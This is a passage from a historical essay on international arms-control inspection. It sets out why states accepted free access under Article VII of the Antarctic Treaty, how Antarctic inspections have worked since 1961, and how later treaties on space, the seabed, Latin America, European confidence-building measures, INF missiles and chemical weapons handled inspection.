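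The veto and the Antarctic invitation fell on the same day, apparently by coincidence. The invitation followed months of discussion in Washington, while the Council was responding to a complaint two weeks old. Because the same Soviet leaders faced both proposals when relations with the United States were in the same state, a general Soviet mood for or against inspection cannot explain the different answers.

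### What the Arctic case cannot settle

The Arctic and Antarctic differed in military importance as well as ownership, which complicates the comparison. The shortest route between American and Soviet bomber bases runs over the Arctic. In February 1958 the Defense Department published a pamphlet calling the region a "hot spot" of the free world's defence, and the United States had a large air base at Thule in Greenland. Nobody was planning to fly bombers over the South Pole. According to Hayton's 1958 article, an Antarctic airfield like Thule would cost some $300 million over six years, and Congress was very unlikely to fund even a smaller one because there was no immediate military need. Some Navy planners already resented what they were spending in Antarctica. According to the same article, Operation Highjump, a training exercise, was held there partly to avoid a show of force in the more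 sensitive Arctic.

The proposals also differed in what they asked governments to give up, which the table sets out.

| Proposal | Ground open to inspection | What the parties would stop doing | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open skies, 1955 | Both countries | Nothing | Did not agree |
| Arctic zone, 1957 | Arctic, Alaska and north-eastern Soviet Union | Nuclear tests for a year, and other steps in a larger package | Belittled it |
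| Arctic zone, 1958 | Much the same | Nothing | Veto |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Everything south of 60° South except the high seas | All military measures and nuclear explosions | Signed |

In June 1957 American officials treated the inspection zone as inseparable from a package that included cuts in armed forces and an end to making nuclear material for weapons. By the following spring they were offering the zone separately, and Dulles said governments could set it up at once without waiting for a summit. This was a worse bargain for Moscow. The Soviet Union would have opened Murmansk and Kamchatka in return for some warning of an attack, while the flights it had complained about continued. In Antarctica, each government that admitted observers also got a promise that its rival would build no bases there. A government might refuse the first arrangement and accept the second even if both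 regions had belonged to nobody.

A proposal to inspect empty, militarily worthless Soviet land to enforce a ban there would help test this view, but no one seems to have made one. The nearest case is Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections a year under a test ban, which he apparently meant for earthquake zones inside the Soviet Union. That offer, like the Soviet Union's acceptance of inspectors at its missile sites in the 1980s, is evidence against the idea that it strictly barred foreign inspectors from its territory.

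The high seas also lie outside national territory. If that were enough to make inspection acceptable, inspection at sea should have been easy to agree on. Instead, the United States wanted the high seas excluded from the treaty. Freedom of navigation, an old American principle, may explain this without any concern for secrecy. Still, neither the American nor the Soviet navy would have welcomed foreign observers aboard its submarines anywhere, so states' willingness to accept inspection seems to depend more on what a place contains than on who owns it.

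### The claimants' example

A further difficulty with this view is that several of the seven claimant governments regarded their sector as part of the nation, yet accepted observers with complete freedom of access to Antarctica. In Chile, the foreign minister took personal charge of the Antarctic commission in 1958, with the minister of defence as his deputy and the chairmen of the congressional foreign affairs committees as members. That May, the Chilean lawyer Julio Escudero warned in the newspaper *El Mercurio* that some of the principles proposed for the conference would lead to long and perhaps impassioned discussion.

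A defender of the view can answer that claimants had little control to lose in Antarctica, unlike in their home territory. Hayton counted about 715 people spending the year there in 1958. Some 340 were American and 175 Soviet, and the remaining 200 or so came from eight other countries, six of them claimants. Australia could not have removed the Soviet stations from its sector, or enforced a right to inspect them as owner of the land, so it gained from the right of inspection in Article VII.

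This answer is fair, but it implies that legal title did not determine whether inspection was acceptable. Argentina and Chile held strong views about title and still admitted foreign observers. They did refuse the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court, which might have ruled on who owned the Antarctic Peninsula. An observer could only report what he found there.

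## How Antarctic inspection has worked since 1961

Observers could report only what their hosts let them see. The treaty came into force in June 1961, and before any inspections took place, American officials had to work out how much to show. By October the United States Navy was asking the State Department what its crews should do if a foreign observer came aboard and wanted to look at secret papers.

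### Classified papers on a supply ship

Article VII opened the Navy's ships to inspection because they unloaded cargo in Antarctica every year for Operation Deep Freeze, which supplied the American stations. The Navy had already limited the code machines and code books on ships that might meet an observer to kinds he could look at without doing lasting damage. But some other classified papers had to stay on board. The USS Arneb carried them at every level of secrecy and would continue to unless ordered otherwise.

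Late in 1961, Owen sent the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency a proposal on what observers could read (*Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*). An observer could examine written material only enough to establish that it was paper, and American personnel would stop him from reading anything marked "Secret" or "Confidential". Stations and ships would keep only the "essential minimum" of classified documents. The Navy wanted this interpretation, but it was not yet policy because Owen was still asking for the agency's agreement. He called the case one of the first instances of "inspection law".

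The reading is defensible, since Article VII does not mention documents and an observer can tell whether a ship is carrying missiles without reading its cables. But whether a naval unit is breaking the treaty can depend on its purpose, and its orders would be the best evidence of that. Under Owen's rule, the observer has to judge from what he sees people doing. American observers would face the same limit at Soviet stations, since Washington could hardly demand to read papers there that it would not show at McMurdo.

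A limit on access therefore appeared within months of the treaty's entry into force, as soon as the United States had something to hide. The memorandum is also evidence that the right of inspection burdened governments, since the Navy had changed what its ships carried in expectation of foreign observers before any had come. Being open to inspection did governments little harm in Antarctica partly because they took steps to limit that harm.

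### Soviet silence and the first visits

Soviet delegates said little about inspection at the first two consultative meetings, in Canberra in 1961 and Buenos Aires in July 1962. At Buenos Aires, one of them insisted that the advance notices governments owe each other under Article VII were a "political" topic connected with the inspection system. According to the State Department report on the meeting, the Soviet ambassador made a point of telling the Americans that the treaty was a fine thing and should be an "example" to other agreements. He probably did not have Article VII in mind, since his government had rejected all international inspection inside the Soviet Union that spring.

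New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at the American McMurdo and South Pole stations. The source is *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a 2024 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS by William Muntean, a former diplomat who led an American inspection in 2020. Starting with an ally's stations made inspection look routine before any country inspected a rival's.

The Americans followed in January 1964 with two teams, whose members the State Department names. Richard Hawkins, John Buckley and George Rathjens visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations. John Guthrie, Jack Ruina and Victor Scheffer, with an interpreter, Michel Ivy, visited French and New Zealand stations and two Soviet ones. The United States could inspect the Soviet stations although the test ban treaty it had signed five months earlier gave it no right to inspect anything inside the Soviet Union.

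Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had told the teams to bear in mind that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative, and that American policy was to keep it that way. The teams submitted their report in May 1964, and the United States published its findings without accusing anyone of breaking the treaty. Observers with such instructions were unlikely to press for access if refused, so their clean report is slightly weaker evidence of compliance. But Phleger had also told the Senate that inspection in Antarctica would give the country practical experience it could use in treaties on nuclear testing and surprise attack, and even an uneventful visit to a Soviet station served that purpose.

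### Who inspects, and where

CSIS reports that the Treaty Secretariat had counted 60 inspections by governments as of early 2024, the latest in February 2020. That count omits an Australian inspection in December 2023 and predates a US one in January 2026, so the total is at least 62. One inspection can cover many stations. Only 13 inspections took place before 1985, about one every two years, compared with slightly more than one a year from 1985 to 2020. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three.

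| Country | Inspections | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 or 17 | Eight of the 13 before 1985; few since 2013 |
| Australia | 12 | One in the first 20 years; the most active inspector this century |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 138 sites, more than any other country; seven joint inspections |
| Argentina and Chile | 6 | All in the areas they claim |
| China | 2 | 1990 and 2015 |
| Russia | 2 | Both in 2012, jointly with the United States |

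The American figure is uncertain. The government called its February 2020 inspection the fifteenth, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*, and Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, counts the January 2026 inspection as the sixteenth. But his CSIS paper gave 17 two years earlier. That paper mentions an inspection since 2013 that included no national security officials, and the government may have left it out of its count. The Australian total comes from the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*.

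CSIS suggests that the Soviet Union was interested in watching its rivals but reluctant to use its right to inspect them, because it opposed inspection in general. If so, it gave up an easy source of information to stay consistent. The United States and its allies have done most of the inspecting, although the treaty gives both sides the same right.

Claimant governments mostly inspect the sector they claim. Only two of the eight British inspections went outside the sector Britain claims. This is partly because their ships and aircraft are already nearby, but CSIS adds that claimants want to know what others are doing in "their" area. That fits the argument that Australia and the other claimants gained something from Article VII that they could not have enforced as owners. In 2020 the American inspection team went to the Ross Sea, which New Zealand claims, without telling New Zealand where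 it was going.

Governments often inspect jointly to share the cost. The treaty does not require this because the United States, after bad experiences with multinational inspection in the Korean War, insisted during the negotiations on a right to inspect alone.

### How much of the continent observers reach

Antarctica has 114 research stations, 44 of them open all year, according to *Pole to Pole*, a newsletter from Newsweek's China Decoded that takes the count from the association of national Antarctic programmes. Tony Press, a former director of the Australian Antarctic Division, and McGee write in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026) that observers rarely reach many facilities and have never reached some, mostly because of distance and cost.

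Some Antarctic sites have gone decades without a visit from observers. Australia inspected six sites in January and February 2020, and four of them had never been inspected before, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*. A fifth, the Russian station Molodezhnaya, had not had observers on the ground since 1983. In December 2023 Australia inspected the French station Dumont d'Urville, which had last received observers in 1995. Yet in early 2020 Australia and the United States inspected the same two sites on the Ross Sea, a South Korean station and a Chinese one under construction, within about six weeks of each other.

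Long gaps between inspections make temporary violations easy to miss. Suppose a government keeps a forbidden device at a station for five years, and visits come 28 years apart, as at Dumont d'Urville. If the government cannot predict the visits, the chance of one during those five years is 5 in 28, or about 18 per cent. A permanent base is far more likely to be visited eventually, though the visit may come decades late.

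Observers can also fly over a station instead of landing. Australia did this in January 2011 at Leningradskaya, a Russian station unused since 1991. Press and McGee recommend more aerial inspections, with new kinds of aircraft, because they would also help governments that have few ships and planes. Aerial photographs would show new buildings and runways but nothing indoors.

Stations usually get some warning of an inspection, although the State Department's compilation *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* describes the system as one of "no-warning" inspections. For its early 2020 inspection, the United States sent the other governments its observers' names in December 2019 but did not say where they would go. The team told the three stations it was coming about 36 hours before reaching the first. That is enough time to hide papers or a small instrument, but not to dismantle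 a launch site. The notice is a courtesy and reduces the risk of accidents in bad weather.

### Notices that governments do not send

Observers depend on the advance notices to know what should be at a station. Since 2012 governments have been supposed to file them in an online system run by the Secretariat. According to CSIS, only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had submitted their annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting, and the number filing had fallen by a fifth. China filed nothing from 2017 to 2022 but has since reported on two seasons. The Secretariat has indicated that hardly any party reports on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires them all to.

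In its *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), which covers the latest season, Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) declares 30 officers and 148 enlisted personnel, no armaments and one ship, the icebreaker Shirase. Observers who met 178 Japanese military personnel would learn nothing that was not already in the report. When a government files nothing, observers cannot easily tell whether it is hiding soldiers or has neglected the paperwork.

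The consultative meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026 adopted a resolution urging governments to "redouble efforts" to use the system, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The resolution is only a recommendation, but the duty it repeats has been binding since 1961. Sending the notices is the easiest part of Article VII to comply with, so the failure to send them is fairly good evidence that most governments worry little about military surprises in Antarctica.

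### What observers have reported

Hosts have generally let observers in. Anne Choquet, a lawyer who specialises in the polar regions, told Polar Journal that every state has agreed to be inspected, including the United States and Russia. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* reports that the head of the 2020 Australian team said no part of any station had been closed to him and that his team arrived "bristling with cameras". The American team that year also saw every part of the stations it visited. It found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty permits.

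No recorded inspection has found a military base, a weapons test or a nuclear explosion, but observers have found environmental faults. The 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection extended inspection to its own rules, and Choquet thinks enforcing them is now inspection's main use. When French and Australian observers visited each other's stations, they paid close attention to diesel tanks, and the Australians advised France to improve its plans for dealing with a leak. In 2020 the Americans "strongly encouraged" China to submit the final environmental evaluation of its new station on Inexpressible Island, which China did in October 2021.

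Observers found real faults and recorded them, and in the Chinese case the government acted. But nobody was hiding a fuel tank or a missing document, so the faults show that observers are attentive but tell us little about whether they would catch a government that meant to deceive them. The methods are not adversarial either. The checklists that the parties adopted in 1995 are optional. After one round of visits by air, described in the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia makes flying inspections*, Australia sent its draft reports to the governments concerned so that they could check the facts.

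### Satellite dishes and a survey ship

Current disputes are mostly about dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reports that China has reference stations for BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, at four of its Antarctic bases. These stations make the system more accurate, which helps both fishing boats and missiles. The Soufan Center also cites a 2023 CSIS warning that a satellite ground station at Qinling, the Chinese base on Inexpressible Island, might intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand, including telemetry (the data a rocket transmits in flight) from their new launch sites.

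China rejects suggestions that its ground stations could be used for espionage. State media said the Antarctic stations would support ocean-monitoring satellites, according to Reuters' *Space power China to build ground stations on Antarctica to support satellites*. When Qinling opened in February 2024, the foreign ministry said it would contribute to scientific understanding and to cooperation between China and other countries.

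Both sides could be right about the same dish. An observer can photograph it, see which way it points and ask the staff what it does, but would need the receiver's settings and logs, and perhaps data held in China, to find out whether it had ever recorded a New Zealand rocket. Owen's 1961 proposal would have kept Soviet observers from seeing this kind of record on American ships. The United States, Russia and the European Union also have satellite navigation systems with equipment that CSIS thinks inspectors should look at, so a rule giving inspectors access to logs would cover American ones too. Even the logs might not settle the legal question, since it is unclear whether listening to a neighbour's rockets is a measure "of a military nature". Muntean recommends more inspections and more detailed notices about such equipment, which would tell governments what is there, though they would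 still disagree about what it is for.

Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, went further, telling Newsweek that the American administration believes China is militarizing some of its bases and has undeclared military personnel there, and probably intelligence officers. He offered no evidence. In January 2026 American officials made an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, in East Antarctica, including China's Zhongshan station. Muntean writes that the inspection was meant to answer questions about potential threats to American security. The meeting in Hiroshima, which all 29 Consultative Parties attended, welcomed the American report. This suggests the report contained no dramatic charge, although the meeting works by consensus and would have avoided a dispute over one in its communiqué.

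Journalists, rather than inspectors, raised the best-documented suspicion of 2026, which is about minerals. The Protocol bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Russia told the Hiroshima meeting that its ship Akademik Aleksandr Karpinsky had carried out seismic and other surveys off West Antarctica in the 2024–25 season, and described them as science. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) compared this account with ship-tracking records, which placed the vessel in the Baltic throughout, some 18,500 kilometres away. The newspaper concluded that the ship had faked its position while looking for oil and gas. The mismatch is hard to explain innocently, though the ship is under American and European sanctions and could have had other reasons to hide. The surveys would look the same whether their purpose was geology or oil. Article VII allows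 inspection of ships only where they load or unload in Antarctica, so no observer had a right to board this one at sea. Reporters caught the discrepancy because Russia had reported the surveys, which is a reason for governments to file the notices that so many neglect.

### Why a clean record proves little

Muntean argues that the long series of inspections shows that the treaty gives governments valuable oversight and deters violations. Neither claim follows from the fact that nobody has found a weapon. Let p be the chance that some government hid a banned weapon in Antarctica at some time since 1961, and d the chance that observers would have found it. The chance of a clean record is then

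$$1 - pd$$

Suppose hardly anyone wanted weapons in Antarctica, so that the probability of a violation, p, was 0.02. Good inspectors, with a detection probability, d, of 0.9, would leave a clean record 98.2 per cent of the time, and poor ones, with d at 0.1, would leave one 99.8 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought good and poor inspection equally likely would, after seeing a clean record, put the chance of good inspection at 49.6 per cent, barely changed from 50. If p were 0.5, the chances of a clean record would be 55 and 95 per cent, and the same person's estimate would fall to about 37 per cent. A clean record is always at least as likely with poor inspectors as with good ones, so it cannot by itself be a reason to think the inspectors are good.

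A defender of inspection can fairly object that p is not fixed, because good inspection deters governments from cheating, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose that p is 0.02 under good inspection and 0.5 under poor inspection. A clean record is then 98.2 per cent likely with good inspectors and 95 per cent likely with poor ones, who would miss nearly all the cheating. Confidence that the inspection is good therefore rises only to about 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result holds as long as poor inspectors miss nearly all cheating.

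Evidence from outside the inspection system, such as a defector's account or an opened archive, would be more useful because it could reveal a weapon that observers had missed. No such case seems to have come to light in more than sixty years, which suggests that cheating was unlikely and that governments kept weapons out of Antarctica because they had no use for them there. Coe and Vaynman's model is another reason for caution about crediting inspection, since the detection needed to deter cheating in the model depends on how much a state hopes to gain by arming. Antarctic inspection may have been good enough because that gain was small.

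Observers could have found some military activities much more easily than others. A missile base would have needed years of construction and many shiploads of cargo, and any Consultative Party could have sent observers to look at it. A receiver tuned to another country's rockets can sit in a hut that observers could walk through without recognizing its purpose.

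## Later treaties as tests of the three explanations

In 1959 the stakes in Antarctica were low, no weapons were deployed there, and it contained neither superpower's home territory. Because all three conditions held at once, the Antarctic case alone cannot show which of them led Moscow to accept free access. Later agreements combined the conditions differently, and the negotiators of several of them had the Antarctic Treaty in mind.

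### Precedent or exception

Governments disagreed from the start about whether the treaty should serve as a model. According to Musto, Eisenhower administration officials were at first pleased that its arms control provisions would "not influence [broader] disarmament negotiations, either favorably or unfavorably". The United States was then the strongest nuclear power and did not want a rule made for Antarctica to bind it elsewhere.

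Other delegations wanted a precedent. Argentina's delegation, which had done most to secure the nuclear ban, celebrated the treaty's "principles and precedents of historical significance". South Africa's delegation hoped the treaty might help free the rest of the world from the threat of war. The New Zealand paper called the treaty the first international system of arms inspection, and an American editorial of late 1959 proposed a similar arrangement for the Arctic to make it harder for the two superpowers to fire intercontinental missiles at each other.

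Herman Phleger, who had led the American delegation, came to accept this view. He told Congress that the treaty was "a precedent in disarmament, prohibition of nuclear weapons, and the law of space". Phleger was defending his own treaty and had reason to make it sound important. But on 22 September 1960, less than ten months after the signing, Eisenhower himself proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that states apply the treaty's principles to outer space and celestial bodies. The Defense Department had insisted that the treaty must not become a precedent for outer space.

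Musto's longer study, *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), finds that later initiatives took broad inspiration from the treaty but that regional differences limited what negotiators could copy. Inspection was among the provisions they found hardest to copy.

### The Moon and Earth orbit

Space was at first a harder case than Antarctica. In early 1957 the United States proposed international checks on the testing of space objects, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and was about to launch a satellite, did not accept. From 1960 to 1962 it would agree to reserve space for peaceful uses only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union dropped this condition after the Limited Test Ban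 Treaty. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The resolution had no provision for verification, but the United States supported it because it judged that its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

On 16 June 1966 both governments submitted draft treaties. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the Americans accepted the wider scope. By September the negotiators had agreed on most of the text. Access to facilities on celestial bodies was one of the few remaining questions, and the two sides settled it in private talks that ended in December.

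The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the Moon in nearly the same words as the Antarctic Treaty, but its inspection article, Article XII, differs. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to other parties' representatives "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the governments can consult and take safety precautions.

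Washington had wanted unrestricted inspection, as in Antarctica. According to Musto, Moscow argued successfully that safety required reciprocal visits with prior approval. The treaty text requires notice and consultation but does not mention a right to refuse, so it is slightly more open than Musto's description. A government that disliked a proposed visit could still drag out the consultations.

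The safety argument was reasonable, because a lunar base would have to keep its crew alive in a vacuum and a spacecraft landing nearby without warning could kill them. In Antarctica a suspicious government can inspect without notice, but on the Moon giving notice is a legal duty. The Soviet Union may also have wanted secrecy, because both countries were developing lunar spacecraft at the time and it disclosed little about its own.

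When the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, nobody had stood on the Moon and no government kept weapons there. Article II also says that no state can own any of it. By all three explanations, the Moon was at least as good a candidate for free access as Antarctica, yet the parties accepted weaker access rights.

Both superpowers already had satellites in orbit. The treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there, and Article XII does not apply, so no party has a right to inspect another's satellites. A party may ask to observe another's launches, but the parties promise only to consider such requests on an equal footing. They therefore agreed to inspection on the Moon, where they had almost nothing to inspect, but kept their satellites and launch sites closed.

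### The seabed

Two years later the superpowers reversed positions. On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to demilitarize the whole seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast and to open all installations there to any party that granted the same right in return. According to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow modeled the inspection provisions on those of the Outer Space Treaty. The American draft of 22 May banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but its ban began three miles from the coast.

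The United States had listening systems on the ocean floor to track submarines and regarded them as essential to its defence. The Soviet ban would have outlawed these systems, and the Soviet inspection article would have let foreign officials examine them. The Soviet Union presumably had less to lose.

American negotiators gave other reasons. They argued that verifying a ban on every kind of weapon would be almost impossible. They said others would notice structures that could handle nuclear weapons, because these would be large and elaborate and a government would have to install several to gain anything. This is a good argument for a narrow ban. They also argued that rules for the Moon would not suit the seabed, because states claimed jurisdiction over many parts of it.

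That second argument is weaker, since Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty had already stopped territorial claims from obstructing inspection, as the Americans knew. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, officials told their negotiators that a similar clause in the Antarctic Treaty had suggested their draft's clause to keep the new treaty from affecting other questions about the law of the sea. The draft included the kind of clause that had made free access possible in Antarctica but did not provide for free access. The telegram proposed verifying the ban by observation for the time being, using capabilities that states had or were developing.

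The two governments submitted a joint draft in October 1969. The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that states generally recognised the need to prevent an arms race on the seabed. Smaller states doubted that they could check anything at such depths, and coastal states feared for their rights. After three revisions, the General Assembly approved the text in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2.

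The Seabed Treaty opened for signature in February 1971. Any party may observe what others do on the seabed beyond 12 miles, as long as it does not interfere. A party that still has doubts must consult the state responsible. If the doubts persist, the parties concerned must cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed, including appropriate inspection" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Seabed Treaty*, a reprint of the text). Inspection therefore requires the suspected state's consent. Parties can also use procedures within the United Nations, but the Soviet Union and the United States both had vetoes in the Security Council.

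Inspection under the Seabed Treaty was hard because of equipment that the treaty did not end up banning. It should have been easy, since no government had put nuclear weapons on the seabed and the zone lay outside territorial waters. Of the later agreements, this treaty gives the clearest evidence that a state's willingness to admit inspectors depends on what they would find, even in a place that belongs to nobody.

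### Latin America

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments signed in 1967, made their region the first populated area free of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, but no government in the region had nuclear weapons of its own. According to Musto, diplomats there dismissed the Antarctic Treaty as having denuclearised an area "of eternal snow".

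The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* separates two conditions that occurred together in Antarctica, because its ban was also early but covered the parties' own territory. Its control system includes safeguards by the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert material from civil nuclear work to weapons. Governments in the region agreed to let international officials into plants on their own soil. It helped that most of them had few nuclear plants and no weapons programme to hide.

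These checks are much narrower than those under Article VII. IAEA inspectors deal with nuclear material and have no general right to walk through an army base. Tlatelolco supports the view that early bans are easier to inspect, and it weakens the view that inspection has to take place outside national territory. It provides little evidence about the superpowers, which opened none of their own territory under it.

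### Inspectors on Soviet soil

The Soviet Union accepted inspectors on its own soil in September 1986, when thirty-five governments, including the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania, agreed in Stockholm on measures to reduce the risk of surprise attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986) reported that Moscow had for the first time accepted automatic on-site inspection of conventional forces deep in its territory. The agreement covered Europe as far east as the Ural Mountains. It was politically but not legally binding, so it was not a treaty.

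A government had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and invite foreign observers to exercises above 17,000 troops. If another state suspected an exercise that nobody had announced, it could demand an inspection. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) (the CSCE was the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe) sets out how this worked:

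- The inspecting state gave its reasons, but a dispute about whether they were valid could not delay the visit.
- The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36.
- Up to four inspectors could survey the area from the ground, from the air or both, and had to finish within 48 hours of reaching it.
- No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.

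Three inspections a year was also Khrushchev's offer for the test ban in the early 1960s, when the West would not go below seven. Here the Western governments accepted three. One reason is that they depended less on inspectors for information, because satellites could detect a large exercise but not a small explosion deep underground.

The document also let governments protect secrets. Inspectors could not enter "sensitive points", military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft, although governments had to keep such areas as small as possible and could not use them to hide an exercise. NATO also failed to get the annual exchange of information it wanted on the numbers and locations of troops.

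The forces were real and stood on home territory, and a surprise attack in Europe was about as serious as any danger in the Cold War. However, the agreement asked governments to give up very little, because they could go on holding exercises as long as they announced the largest ones one or two years ahead. The exemptions also limited the harm that exposure could do. Governments made only five inspections in 1987, and the United States made one of them, according to Harahan's 1993 official history of the American inspection agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

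### Eight hundred inspections for a missile ban

The INF Treaty of December 1987 met none of the Antarctic conditions. The missiles it banned were among the most feared weapons in Europe, both governments had deployed them, and inspectors had to visit bases and factories in the Soviet Union and the United States. Inspectors also visited bases in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and five Western European countries, so allied governments had to admit them too.

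By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. These totals exceed the numbers the two sides had deployed because they include stored and shorter-range missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction and also checked sites. In July and August 1988, according to FAS, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites to check that the declared missiles and equipment were there. Soviet teams made 31 inspections. Teams later returned to confirm that sites had closed.

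After that, each side could visit the other's declared and former sites at short notice. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the quotas as 20 visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's former missile plants around the clock for up to 13 years. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors at Magna in Utah. When the inspections ended on 31 May 2001, the Americans had made 851 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540.

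The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 554 Soviet inspections by June 1994, more than the later total, so the two sources must count differently. The agency's figure includes 279 entries for continuous monitoring, which seem to be staff changes at Magna. Its count of short-notice visits is more useful. By June 1994 each side had made 105 of them, every one the quotas allowed for the first six years (three years at 20 and three at 15). The Antarctic Treaty sets no quota, and all the Consultative Parties together have made only about 62 inspections since 1961.

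The INF inspections were in one respect less intrusive than Antarctic ones, because inspectors could go only to sites that the parties had listed and so could not find a missile hidden at an unlisted base. Even a missile at a listed site could escape inspection. If the Americans picked their 20 short-notice visits at random from about 130 Soviet sites, a site that hid a missile for a year would have about a 15 per cent chance of a visit. Inspectors were most useful for confirming what was at the listed sites at the start and what happened to it, while satellites and other national technical means had to monitor the rest.

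The two governments also worked to limit what inspectors learned. At Cape Canaveral, where the Americans had tested one of the missiles, the Soviet team could see only the old launch complex, the assembly buildings and the road between them, according to FAS. At a Maryland plant that had made launchers, managers rehearsed the visit for months and briefed more than 4,000 employees on security. Escorts accompanied each team throughout. Harahan records that the director of the FBI chose the new American inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. He also gives early estimates of up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

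Exposure therefore harmed the inspected governments, and they spent money to limit the harm. They accepted it because the treaty removed something that mattered. In the simple condition, b was large enough to outweigh an e that would have been unreasonable in Antarctica.

In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, and it gave formal notice on 2 February 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that he cited Russian violations as a key reason. By then there had been no inspections for more than 17 years. The lack of inspections may not explain the treaty's collapse, because inspectors at the old sites might have missed a new missile that Russia built and tested somewhere else.

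### What had changed by 1987

Americans had been proposing on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before Moscow agreed. There are several accounts of why it agreed when it did.

One account credits Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. The Soviet ambassador in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, told reporters that Gorbachev had promised more openness and that the inspection agreement was "a real step". The dates fit this account. The Stockholm agreement came in September 1986, and Gorbachev accepted intrusive verification in principle when he met Reagan in Reykjavik in October, according to an INF history published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Grinevsky was praising his own leader, but if he was right, a change of government did more to make inspection possible than any change in the weapons or the territory.

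Another explanation is that the Soviet Union accepted inspection in 1987 because it badly wanted American missiles out of Western Europe. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy these new missiles, and by the mid-1980s they could reach vital Soviet targets within a short flight time. Only a treaty would remove them, and the United States insisted that it include inspection. This explains why the Soviet Union was willing to accept so much more inspection in 1987 than in 1963, when it stood to gain an end to tests that its own weapons designers wanted to continue. It does not explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspection at Stockholm, since that agreement removed no missiles.

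A third explanation is that inspections had come to expose fewer secrets. Coe and Vaynman point out that negotiators had redesigned inspections to protect secrets. Satellites had also left less to hide, since a Soviet missile base that American satellites had photographed for years had fewer secrets left than one in 1959.

Gorbachev's arrival seems the best explanation of the timing, because Moscow changed its position on two quite different agreements within a few weeks. It doesn't explain the details well. An openness policy would not by itself have produced lists of permitted sites, quotas and exempt areas, and the Soviet government did not offer Americans the freedom of movement in Russia that they had in Antarctica. We would need Soviet records from those months to say how much each cause contributed.

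### A right to go anywhere, and its limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closest to Article VII in its wording, and it applies to home territory. The United States and Russia still had large stockpiles of chemical weapons when they signed it. Its Article IX lets a party request a challenge inspection of any place under another party's control, with an international team sent "anywhere without delay". The inspected government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border.

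The convention almost reverses the veto that Moscow had wanted in Geneva. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the treaty organisation's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or beyond the convention's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A government therefore cannot block a visit with the help of a few allies on the council, and an accuser needs the support of only just over a quarter of the members.

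Once the team arrives, however, the inspected government may protect sensitive installations and withhold confidential information unrelated to the convention. It may also propose other ways of showing compliance instead of giving full access. The text of the Antarctic Treaty has no such rule, although Owen's proposal about classified papers on American ships had much the same effect. The inspected government can also refuse to admit an observer from the accusing state, and the only penalty is that the final report records the refusal.

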